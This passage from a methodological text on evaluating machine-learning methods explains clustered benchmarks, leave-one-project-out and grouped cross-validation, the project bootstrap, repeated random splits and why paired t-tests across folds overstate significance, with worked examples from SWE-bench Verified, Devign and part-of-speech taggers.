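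SWE-bench Verified is almost as lopsided. *SWE-ABS* lists 231 of the 500 items under Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 under SymPy, but only two under Seaborn and one under Flask. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) uses this imbalance by drawing all its test tasks from Django, where a model that does well on SWE-bench Verified should be most likely to do well.

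When projects differ in size, the design effect uses $\sum_j m_j^2/n$ in place of $m$. Anglin gives the average group size as a reasonable approximation, but it fails when one project dominates. In SWE-bench Verified, the average size is 42 items, while $\sum_j m_j^2/n$ is 129. If $r$ were 0.1, using the average size would give an effective sample size of 99 instead of the correct 36. For an average over items, the 12 projects provide about as much information on differences between projects as four projects of equal size would.

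An average over projects can instead depend too much on small projects. Flask's single item would count for a twelfth of the score, so one answer could move the result by 8.3 points. One compromise is to weight each project by $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma_w^2/m_j)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true scores between projects and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of items within a project. With the figures from the 20-project example ($\tau^2 = 0.021$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.189$), Flask would get about a tenth of Django's weight. But $\tau^2$ is hard to estimate from a few projects, so it is usually simpler to report both averages and list the score and size of every project.

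*SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of larger programming tasks, takes 26 of its 48 items from one project, the data-management tool DVC. It reports low scores on every project, so DVC alone does not explain the low overall score. But these per-project scores are averages over 11 models, so they cannot show whether the ranking of the models would change if DVC counted for less.

### Leave-one-project-out testing and grouped folds

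In leave-one-project-out testing, each project is used once to test a model trained on all the others. With $k$ projects, this takes $k$ rounds of training and gives one score per project.

In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) used this design to study fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash. They wanted to predict on which days programmers introduced a vulnerability, so that code from those days could get extra fuzzing. Their dataset covers 15 projects and 15,210 days with code changes, of which 347 introduced a vulnerability. For each test project, they trained on the other 14 and repeated this with 30 seeds.

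That produced 450 scores for each version of the method, but Kato and colleagues did not count them as 450 observations. They averaged the 30 repetitions and compared the versions on 15 pairs of numbers, one pair per project. To see why, let $\tau^2$ be the variance of scores between projects and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance between seeds. If the project scores are independent, the average over $k$ projects and $R$ seeds has variance

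$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{R}\right).$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. If nearly all the variation is between projects, treating the 450 scores as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5. Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication.

The average PR-AUC rose from 0.06 to 0.10 when Kato and colleagues added data on how much of the code earlier fuzzing had reached, and the score improved in 14 of the 15 projects. Individual scores are noisy because each project has only 23 positive days on average, but noise alone would rarely produce improvements in so many projects. The result may not extend to projects with few known vulnerabilities, because the study excluded every project with fewer than ten positive days, which left 15 of 255 code repositories.

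Leave-one-project-out testing has a reputation for unstable results because its training sets overlap so much, but research on single items suggests that overlap alone is a poor reason to reject the method. With 15 projects, any two training sets share 13 of their 14 projects. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) criticizes leave-one-out testing with single items for this overlap, and adds that the individual test results can be unstable and that the many rounds of training take a lot of compute. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) disputes the criticism about overlap, reporting that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold design, provided that the variance due to sampling the data does not grow with the size of the training set.

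A more serious limitation is that leave-one-project-out testing has only one possible set of folds. Running it again with new seeds shows how much scores vary between training runs, but not what they would have been with 15 other projects. More generally, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* notes that repeating cross-validation on a fixed dataset measures the variation from splitting the data but not the uncertainty from sampling it. Small projects are also a problem, because a project with one item can only score 0% or 100%, and recall is undefined for a project without positive items.

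Grouped folds need less training. The evaluator divides the projects among, say, five folds and keeps each project whole. With 20 projects there are about 2.5 billion ways to form five folds of four, and each can give a different average. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) examines the same problem in programs that recognise facial movements, where the groups are people instead of projects. It finds that scores vary measurably with how people are assigned to folds, and proposes leaving out one whole dataset at a time, which removes that variation. But scores on the held-out datasets are hard to compare because the datasets differ so much. One movement occurs in 1% of the material in one dataset and 65% in another.

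Grouped folds can also be very uneven in size. In a dataset with the same project sizes as SWE-bench Verified, the fold with Django would have at least 231 items, while the other four would average at most 67. The model tested on Django would train on at most 269 items, and the others on about 430 or more. A low score on that fold could reflect Django's difficulty or the shortage of training data. The evaluator can reduce the imbalance by placing the largest projects first, each in a separate fold, and then using the small ones to even out the numbers of items and positive cases. Repeating the evaluation with several assignments will show how much the result depends on the grouping.

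### Resampling by project

Resampling by project, also known as the cluster bootstrap, gives a margin of error without a formula for the standard error. From a benchmark with $k$ projects, the evaluator draws $k$ projects at random with replacement, keeping all the items in each, and calculates the score. The evaluator repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two methods, the evaluator scores both on the same draws.

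With few projects, the interval from resampling is too narrow. In the invented table, method B's lead over method A is −10 points on the web server and 20, 10 and 20 points on the other projects, for an average of 10. There are 256 equally likely ways to draw four projects from these four with replacement, and B leads in 237 of them, or 93%. The middle 95% of the resampled averages runs from −2.5 to 20 points. The t distribution gives an interval twice as wide, from −12.5 to 32.5 points.

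Part of the reason is that, with $k$ projects, the standard deviation of the resampled averages is only $\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$ times what it should be, or 0.87 times for four projects. Unlike the t distribution, resampling also doesn't account for the chance that the four projects happen to be unusually alike. Four projects are too few to establish even a 10-point lead when their individual results vary this much.

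Anglin tested the method in simulations that grouped texts by person instead of by project. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score less than 90% of the time. A hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws texts from each person, raised that share. Adding an artificial person with one right and one wrong answer before the draw also raised it. With 20 people, the intervals contained the true score 94.7% of the time with both changes and 91.7% with only the artificial person. For groups with only about three items, the second draw makes the interval wider than necessary.

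All these versions reuse scores that were already computed, so they don't show how the results would have changed if the model had trained on other projects. Averaging over several grouped splits shows only part of that variation.

### A test on one project: Devign

Devign is a collection of C functions labelled as vulnerable or not. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (Chiu, 2026) used it to test a simple detector based on words in the code and measures such as length. The data came from two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. For the cross-project split, Chiu trained the detector on FFmpeg's 9,769 functions and tested it on QEMU's 17,549. The best PR-AUC was 0.642 on a random split and 0.436 on the cross-project split.

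A model that ranks functions at random has an expected PR-AUC about equal to the share of vulnerable functions, which was 45.6% in the random test set and 42.6% in QEMU. The detector was therefore well above chance on the random split but only 0.01 above it on QEMU. Its best F1 scores were 0.62 on the random test set and 0.44 on QEMU, both lower than the 0.63 and 0.60 that flagging every function as vulnerable would score.

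The 17,549 test functions all come from one project, QEMU. The binomial standard error of an accuracy score, which treats them as independent, would be at most 0.4 points. But if $r$ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about ten independent functions for predicting performance on other projects, and the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 16 points. The value of $r$ has to come from elsewhere, because one test project provides no information on how projects differ. Resampling by project fails for the same reason, since every draw is QEMU and the resulting interval has zero width.

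Training on QEMU and testing on FFmpeg would give a second score, but from the same pair of projects. Chiu also trained on 21,854 functions for the random split, more than twice as many as for the cross-project test, which complicates the comparison between the splits. The experiment shows that this detector, trained on FFmpeg, hardly works on QEMU, but not how much a cross-project split lowers scores in general.

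### Conclusions that change with the projects

Kamei and colleagues cite a 2009 study of cross-project defect prediction in which Zimmermann and others tried 622 combinations of training and test data. Only 21 gave acceptable results, so a paper that tests a few favourable combinations can easily give the wrong impression.

Bangash and colleagues tested five methods on the releases of 14 projects, always training on earlier releases and testing on later ones from other projects. They moved the cutoff date forward in six-month steps, which changed the projects in both the training and test sets. The F1 of a method by Nam and Kim fell from above 0.8 at one cutoff to about 0.35 at the next. Across cutoffs and training periods, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.05 and 0.09 for all five methods. AUC was steadier, with a standard deviation below 0.05. The changing share of defective items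 probably explains part of this difference.

Four of the five methods ranked differently than in ordinary cross-validation. Their average F1 scores all lay between 0.33 and 0.38, so differences between projects could easily reorder them, and leads of 0.01 or 0.02 did not hold when the projects and periods changed. Nam and Kim's method averaged 0.48 to 0.50, and its lead of about 0.1 kept it first overall under every way of choosing the training and test periods.

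The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of projects. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 methods by the money they would save, counting both needless inspections and missed defects. On average, treating all code as defective was better than using the methods. Only one method significantly beat this rule, on one of three cost measures and in one of two collections of projects. The ranking by cost was uncorrelated with an earlier ranking by measures such as AUC and F1.

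A recent result from Rao and Chimalakonda depends on how they count projects. They asked whether bug reports from a second project help when the project of interest has few of its own. From 13 projects they formed 63 pairs, in which one project supplied extra training data and the other was used for testing. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, the average over bug reports of a score that is 1 if the right file comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. The extra data raised the score of a model called BLAZE from 0.269 to 0.298. Over the 63 pairs, this gain was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

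But each target appears in about five pairs. Those pairs use the same test reports and the same baseline, which Rao and Chimalakonda ran only once per target. If that run happened to score low, all of that target's pairs would show a gain. When they grouped the pairs by target, BLAZE's gain was no longer significant. Another model, TRANP-CNN, improved from 0.165 to 0.214 and gained in 81% of pairs, and its gain remained significant after grouping.

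BLAZE's average gain also depends on the size of the target projects. It was 0.047 for projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code, 0.027 for medium-sized ones and −0.001 for those with more than 300,000. A benchmark of only large projects would have shown no benefit. However, only four of the targets are large, and for one of them, Ansible, the search program missed the right file in more than two-thirds of the reports. A team with a large codebase therefore has reason to expect less than the average gain, and to try the extra data on its own bug reports before relying on it.

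## One split or many

After choosing a rule for splitting the data, an evaluator has to decide how many splits to draw. With a standard split, every method trains and tests on the same items. In repeated splitting, the evaluator trains and tests on many splits of the same dataset and averages the scores. Language researchers have argued about the choice since 2019, when a re-run of some well-known comparisons gave a different ranking on random splits.

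### Six taggers on 20 random splits

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers have compared English taggers on one split of articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for tuning and 22 to 24 for testing. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine taggers, each with a reported record accuracy on this split. Three failed to compile or run, leaving six.

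On the standard split, the six taggers ranked as published, and every lead was statistically significant. Gorman and Bedrick then shuffled the sentences into 20 random splits, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and retrained all six taggers on each. They did this with the original labels, from the Penn Treebank, and with those of OntoNotes, for which a single annotator relabelled much of the same text. The table shows each tagger's lead over the next-best one on the standard split, and the number of random splits on which that lead was significant:

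| Comparison | Lead, Penn Treebank | Significant splits | Lead, OntoNotes | Significant splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 0.57 points | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 20 of 20 |

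Most of the ranking held, with the clear exception of the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. LAPOS scored higher on 2 of the 20 random splits with the Penn Treebank labels and on 14 with the OntoNotes labels. Gorman and Bedrick think the Stanford tagger fits the peculiarities of the standard split. Researchers may adapt their methods to a test set without noticing, and a method that does not beat the record on the standard split rarely gets published.

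The table partly supports them. The lead's small size does not fully explain why it disappeared, because even smaller leads of 0.08 and 0.07 points held on at least 19 of the 20 splits. But the random splits also changed the task. The Stanford tagger did better than LAPOS on words that did not occur in the training data, labelling 90.6% of them correctly compared with 88.7%. Shuffling sentences puts parts of the same article in both training and test, so fewer test words are new. Gorman and Bedrick give the example of "asbestos", which occurs 15 times in one training article of the standard split but only once in the test set. The random splits may therefore have removed some of the cases in which the Stanford tagger does best. Drawing 20 splits of whole articles would show whether the standard split was unusual by chance or a harder kind of test.

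### Random splits and new text

*Is the Best Better?* (Szymański and Gorman, 2020) ranked the same six taggers with cross-validation and a Bayesian analysis. Both studies drew all their test data from the same collections as the training data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) objects that users apply a tagger to texts from other sources, and that random splits overestimate its performance.

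They tested this on seven language tasks. Besides random splits, they tried two kinds of deliberately biased split. One put the longest sentences in the test part, and the other, an adversarial split, made the test part as unlike the training part as an approximate search could. They also tested each model on a new sample from a similar source, such as reports from the news agency Xinhua for a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. For most tasks, they measured how much of a guessing baseline's error the model removed. With $p_s$ for the model's score and $p_b$ for the baseline's, this is

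$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}.$$

If guessing gets 50% right and a model gets 90% right, the model removes 80% of the errors that guessing makes, so $r$ is 0.8. For headlines, the baseline copied the input sentence.

| Task | Random | Long sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
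| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks, including judging the quality of translations. Adversarial splits overestimated it for four of the seven. They came closer to the new-sample results on average, but no kind of biased split was reliable. On the emoji task, the model scored worse than guessing on the adversarial split but better than guessing on the new sample.

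The ranking could change too. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the last layer of their tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. They therefore want benchmarks to provide several independent test sets, and recommend biased splits only where that is not feasible. According to *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), however, Liu and others (2023) found that in speech recognition, random splits gave a more comprehensive picture of a model than adversarial splits, which are one kind of biased split.

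The two sides of the dispute are estimating different things. Let $\mu_{\text{random}}$ be a method's average score over all random splits and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ its expected score on the texts a user cares about. If $V$ is the variance of the measured score, its mean squared distance from $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is

$$(\mu_{\text{random}} - \mu_{\text{new}})^2 + V.$$

Repeated splitting reduces only $V$. Suppose that random splits are 4 points too optimistic and that one split has a standard error of 2 points. The typical error is then $\sqrt{16 + 4} = 4.5$ points. Cutting the standard error to 1 point lowers it only to 4.1, so a user who needs to know the score on new text would do better to collect a new test set. In a comparison of two methods, the optimism matters only if it differs between them, which happens when one method depends more on the similarity between training and test data,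 as the tagger with the extra layer apparently did.

### The case for a fixed test set

A fixed test set lets researchers compare their results with published ones without rerunning anyone else's code. It also requires training each method only once. Gorman and Bedrick had to use a computing grid to retrain Flair, their most accurate tagger, and they note that many researchers could not afford this. A fixed test set also prevents one method from getting an easier test than another, but repeated splitting does too if all methods use the same splits.

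Researchers can gradually adapt to a fixed test set, but the effect seems to be smaller in practice than in theory. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory, which shows that someone who sees the scores of all earlier models can raise the next score without improving the method. With $i$ looks at a test set of $N$ items, the possible inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{i/N}$. The paper also cites a study of competitions on the website Kaggle that found no significant effect of this kind in classification, and work by Recht and others (2019), who tested image classifiers on a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. Scores fell on the new set, but the ranking stayed consistent, and harder images could explain the drop.

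This evidence fits the tagger results better than the dispute suggests, since most of the taggers' ranking also stayed the same. A fixed test set can put methods in roughly the right order and still get a close pair wrong. Dehghani and colleagues accept a single split for some benchmarks if researchers periodically check the ranking on new data. For new benchmarks, they propose publishing several fixed splits and having every paper report results on all of them, which would show how much scores vary and allow statistical tests across papers.

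### How much each source of chance contributes

Repeated splitting is worth the extra computation only if the choice of data changes scores substantially. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this effect on five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of chance, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, which draws a training set at random with replacement and tests on the items left out.

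The choice of data caused the most variance. The network's random starting weights and the order of the training items each generally caused less than half as much. Half the variance still means a standard deviation 0.7 times as large, so the seed matters too. Tuning contributed about as much variance as the starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this by running each of three common search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

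They also compared these figures with published records, where the average improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single run. A one-sided test at the 5% level between two independent runs requires a lead of $1.645 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.3$ such standard deviations, so a typical published improvement would not be significant if each method had only one run.

In most smaller studies, the choice of data affects scores more than the seed does. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) reports results on five datasets of networks, such as links between products or users. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.50 points between seeds on a fixed split and 0.56 to 1.00 points between splits. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), two of three seeds selected the same test problems. Their scores differed by 1.5 points,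 while the third seed, which selected different problems, gave a score 11.0 points away. Each of the three subject areas had only five to ten problems, so the choice of a few had a large effect on the score.

There are exceptions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training an existing language model further on a language with little available text. The choice of items for its 1,000-item benchmark gave a margin of 3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. An evaluator should therefore measure both sources of variation in a small trial before deciding which one to ignore.

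### The variance of an average over K splits

Suppose an evaluator draws $K$ random splits of one dataset, trains on each and averages the scores $E_1, \dots, E_K$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the score from one split and $c$ the covariance between the scores from two splits. Both are defined across many hypothetical teams that each collect a dataset of the same size. The covariance is positive because splits of the same dataset share items, so a team that happens to collect easy items will tend to get high scores on all its splits.

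The derivation is the same as for the design effect, with splits in place of items. There are $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{E}) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\,c}{K^2} = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{(K-1)\,c}{K}.$$

The ratio $c/s^2$ is the between-fold correlation. As $K$ grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches $c$. The standard error stays above $\sqrt{c}$ no matter how many splits the evaluator draws, and only more data can lower that limit.

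To use the formula, the evaluator needs a value for $c$. Nadeau and Bengio proposed the approximation $c = t s^2$, where $t$ is the share of the items in the test part. Two random test parts have, on average, a share $t$ of their items in common. If the choice of training data did not affect which items a model gets wrong, these common items would be the only link between the two scores. With $s = 2$ points and a test part of 20%, $s^2$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.8:

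| Splits | $s^2/K$ | $(K-1)c/K$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 points |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.55 points |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.20 points |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.06 points |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.98 points |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.91 points |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 points |

Going from one split to five lowers the standard error by 0.8 points, and going from five to 20 lowers it by only 0.22. The limit of 0.89 is $2/\sqrt{5}$, the standard error of a test on the whole dataset, which has five times as many items as one test part. Five random splits do not reach this limit because each item has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of never being in a test part, while other items are in several. Five-fold cross-validation tests every item exactly once, so under the same assumption it would reach 0.89 after only five rounds of training.

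It is also pseudo-replication to calculate the standard error from the spread of the $K$ scores as if they were independent. Their variance around their average is only $s^2 - c$, or 3.2 in the example. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives 0.40 points, less than half the correct 0.98. More splits make the mistake worse, because the calculated standard error approaches zero while the true one does not. The mistake cannot be fully corrected from the scores alone. Nadeau and Bengio proved that, in general, no linear or quadratic formula based on the individual test results gives an unbiased estimate of the variance.

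Repeating the split also helps in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues) compared 12 ways of estimating a model's performance on data from 18 software systems. Estimates from a single random split had 1.5 to 9.6 times the variance of those from the best methods, and 1.5 to 3.3 times the bias (the average distance from performance on unseen data). For one type of model, repeating the split 100 times reduced the variance by 40% to 68%, depending on the measure.

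Tantithamthavorn and colleagues recommend the out-of-sample bootstrap, which works like the resampling in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments. It draws as many training items as the dataset contains, with replacement, and tests on the roughly 37% of items it did not draw. They found it especially useful for small datasets, which are common in their field. In 77% of 101 public defect datasets, the rarer class, usually the defective parts, had fewer than ten examples for each input variable. Yet of 183 earlier studies that tested their models by splitting or resampling the data, 45% used a simple split into training and test data and only one used a bootstrap.

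### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues found that stopping after about five splits can be much too early for some algorithms, although the table seems to suggest it when the test part is 20%. They measured the benefit of repeated splitting as a sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to give as little test noise as the average over $K$ splits. With test parts of 200 items, a sample gain of 5 means that the average has as little test noise as one test on 1,000 items.

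To measure the gain, they took small datasets from much larger collections and used the remaining items to determine each trained model's true score almost exactly. They subtracted that true score from the measured one and calculated how much the difference varied. If the number of test items were all that mattered, the approximation by Nadeau and Bengio would give a gain of $K/(1 + (K-1)t)$, which can never exceed $1/t$, or 5 for a test part of 20%. These are their results for simulated data with 1,000 training items:

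| Algorithm | Gain after 20 splits | Gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the approximation | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Random features | 8.6 | 15 |

Ridge regression, a stable form of linear regression, matches the prediction almost exactly. It produces nearly the same model on every split, so testing an item a second time reveals little. The neural network and the random-features method, which makes some random choices at every fit, produce models that make different mistakes, so testing the same item with several of them averages out some of the luck. On real data (images of tissue samples and restaurant and shop reviews), gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. Further runs on the tissue images gave gains in accuracy of 5.5 to 16.1.

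A gain of 15 does not shrink the standard error of the whole score by a factor of $\sqrt{15}$, because Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's true score and so removed the variation in how good the models were. The expected score $S_n(A)$ of a learning algorithm is an average over training sets, so its margin of error should include the luck of the training data. All the splits of a small dataset share much of that luck. The covariance between the original scores was typically ten to a thousand times as large as the covariance left after the subtraction. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation can therefore overstate the test noise and still understate the total error in the same experiment.

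### A rule for stopping

The sample gain requires far more labelled data than most evaluators have. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic, the redundancy, that needs only the splits already run. After three splits, the evaluator takes each pair of splits and finds the items that were in both test parts. For these items, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the errors of the two models. The redundancy $\omega$ is the average of these correlations, $\rho$, multiplied by the test share:

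$$\omega = t\rho, \qquad \text{sample gain} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}.$$

Suppose the test part is 20% of the data. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the redundancy is 0.18 and the expected gain after 20 splits is 4.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the redundancy is 0.06 and the expected gain is 9.3. The higher the redundancy, the less reason there is to run more splits.

Across 663 simulated combinations of algorithm and data, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain after 20. On 36 combinations with tissue images, it was −0.90. These figures are averages over many runs, but an evaluator has only one, so Eve and colleagues also tested the rule on 12,150 single runs in a preregistered test. None of the third of runs with the highest redundancy came from a combination with a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits, but only 34% of the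 third with the lowest redundancy came from one with a gain of at least 7. The rule is therefore more reliable for deciding when to stop than for predicting that more splits will help.

It also works only for measures that are averages over items, which excludes AUC. Each test part needs at least four or five items so that pairs of splits have items in common. The redundancy concerns only test noise, so it doesn't show whether the whole dataset is large enough.

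### Repeated seeds on one split

Many papers on neural networks report an average over several seeds on the standard split. This measures how much training varies, but it leaves the luck of the split in place. Let $a$ be the part of the variance that comes from the choice of training and test items, and $b$ the part that comes from the seed. The average over $M$ seeds on one split has variance

$$a + \frac{b}{M}.$$

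In the example with a standard error of 2 points, suppose $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1. A hundred seeds lower the variance from 4 to 3.01 and the standard error to 1.73 points. Two splits would lower the standard error more, to 1.55 points, according to the earlier table. If an algorithm makes no random choices, $b$ is zero and the extra runs only repeat the first result.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the options on their five tasks against fully new runs, each with its own split, seed and search for good settings. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was never better than averaging two fully new runs. Changing only the data was as good as averaging 2 to 10 fully new runs, depending on the task. Changing the data and all the random choices in training, but tuning only once, was as good as averaging 2 to 100 fully new runs.

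An evaluator with enough compute for 20 training runs should therefore use 20 splits with a new seed for each, rather than four splits with five seeds each. The seed variance shrinks to $b/20$ in both cases, but the variance from the choice of split shrinks further with 20 splits. Running a few extra seeds on one split still helps to estimate $b$.

### When the usual winner has the lower average

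A few failed training runs can make a method's average misleadingly different from its usual result. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the number of stars in Yelp reviews. With 3,000 training items, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, but it occasionally failed to learn, so BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy.

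A method can win most runs and still have a lower average score than its competitor. Suppose method A scores 60% in nine runs out of ten and 20% in the tenth, while method B always scores 58%. A wins 90% of the time, but its average is only 56%. The chance of seeing A's failure is 10% with a single split and 88% with 20 splits. A larger test set would not help, because it would only measure the same successful run more precisely.

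In the Yelp experiment, BERT ranked first in 24% of runs that used a single split and in 56% of runs that averaged over 20 splits. With extra test data, a single split never put BERT first in more than 18% of runs. Even 56% is little better than a coin toss, so 20 splits were not enough to settle which method had the higher average.

The average is also not always the right basis for choosing a method. A team that can recognise a failed run on its validation data and train again may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but it should then count the retraining as part of the learning algorithm and test the whole procedure. A team that will train automatically and use the resulting model without checking it should prefer the method with the higher average. Either way, a report should list the score on every split, since an average of 56% could come from method A or from a method that always scores 56%.

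### Choosing the number of splits

Whether an evaluator needs repeated splits depends on how large a difference they want to detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, one split is enough to show that a method with 85% beats one with 60%, but not that 81% beats 79%. Repetition matters most for small datasets. Eve and colleagues report that more than half of the most-used datasets on OpenML, a public collection, have fewer than 1,000 items. Yet in a review of nearly 11,000 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% reported using cross-validation.

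A practical plan is to start with five-fold cross-validation, or with three to five random splits if the evaluator wants to calculate the redundancy. If the methods are still close and the redundancy is low, 20 splits are a reasonable next step. Every split should follow the rule chosen for the intended use, such as keeping each project whole for a cross-project comparison. For classification, keeping the share of each class equal across splits is also worthwhile. Eve and colleagues found no drawback to doing this. It made almost no difference for three image networks that learned well, but it halved the variance in accuracy for a fourth that often gave nearly the same answer to every item.

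The computing time needed to evaluate on many splits usually depends mainly on tuning. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search for settings each time and 21 hours with a single search. But if the evaluator tunes on one split and then draws new ones, some of the items used for tuning will end up in later test parts. The evaluator can avoid this leak by setting aside a group of items for tuning and never testing on them. The settings may still suit some splits better than others, so the results describe the algorithm with those settings rather than the whole procedure including tuning.

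The evaluator should publish the list of items in each split so that others can test new methods on the same ones. If the claim is about text, code or images from other sources, the evaluator should spend part of the budget on an independent test set, as Søgaard and colleagues advise. When a model is too expensive to retrain on new splits, the evaluator can vary only the test items and the random sampling of the model's answers.

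## Testing whether one method beats another across folds

Suppose an evaluator runs methods A and B on the same ten folds. A scores 1.5 points higher on average, and the per-fold differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The evaluator wants to know whether A would also have the higher average on other datasets of the same size and kind. The usual significance tests produce false positives too often, because they treat ten folds of one dataset like ten separate datasets.

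Running both methods on the same folds is worthwhile whichever test follows. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the two methods use unrelated folds, the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. On shared folds, a hard fold lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the standard deviation of the differences can fall to 2.0 points.

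### The ordinary paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the average difference $\bar{D}$ by its estimated standard error. With $J$ differences that have a standard deviation of $S$, the result is

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{S/\sqrt{J}} = \frac{1.5}{2.0/\sqrt{10}} = 2.37.$$

If A and B were equally good and the ten differences were independent, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the evaluator would declare A better. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from 0.1 to 2.9 points.

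But the differences are not independent. Any two of the ten training sets have eight of their nine folds in common, and each test fold is part of the training data in the other nine rounds. If the dataset happens to contain many items that A learns well from, A gains in every fold. The difference in fold $k$ therefore has three parts:

$$D_k = \mu + u + e_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average difference, $u$ is the luck of this dataset, which is the same in all ten folds, and $e_k$ is the luck of the single fold. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one difference and $\rho$ the between-fold correlation. Then $u$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $e_k$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging over folds shrinks only the second of these:

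$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}$$

This is the earlier formula for an average over $K$ splits, applied to differences. The paired t-test leaves out the first term.

### Why one round cannot reveal the correlation

The evaluator could correct the test if $\rho$ were known, but the ten differences do not contain that information. The dataset's luck moves all of them up or down by the same amount, so it has no effect on their spread. On average, $S^2$ equals $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and many combinations of $\rho$ and $\sigma^2$ give the same product. In the example $S^2$ is 4, which fits every row of this table:

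| Between-fold correlation | Variance of one difference | Standard error of the average | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.63 points | 2.37 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 0.78 points | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.92 points | 1.63 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.18 points | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.45 points | 1.03 | 0.33 |

The same ten numbers can be fairly strong evidence for A or hardly any. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a K-fold average without bias for every possible distribution of the data. The theorem does not rule out estimates that are good under extra assumptions, or cautious ones that tend to overestimate the variance. It also applies only to standard K-fold cross-validation, so another option is to divide the data differently. Every remedy below uses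 one of these three approaches.

### How often the ordinary test is wrong

The three-part model gives the false positive rate directly. The next table assumes normally distributed differences and the same correlation between every pair of folds. The corrected test in the last column assumes a correlation of 0.1.

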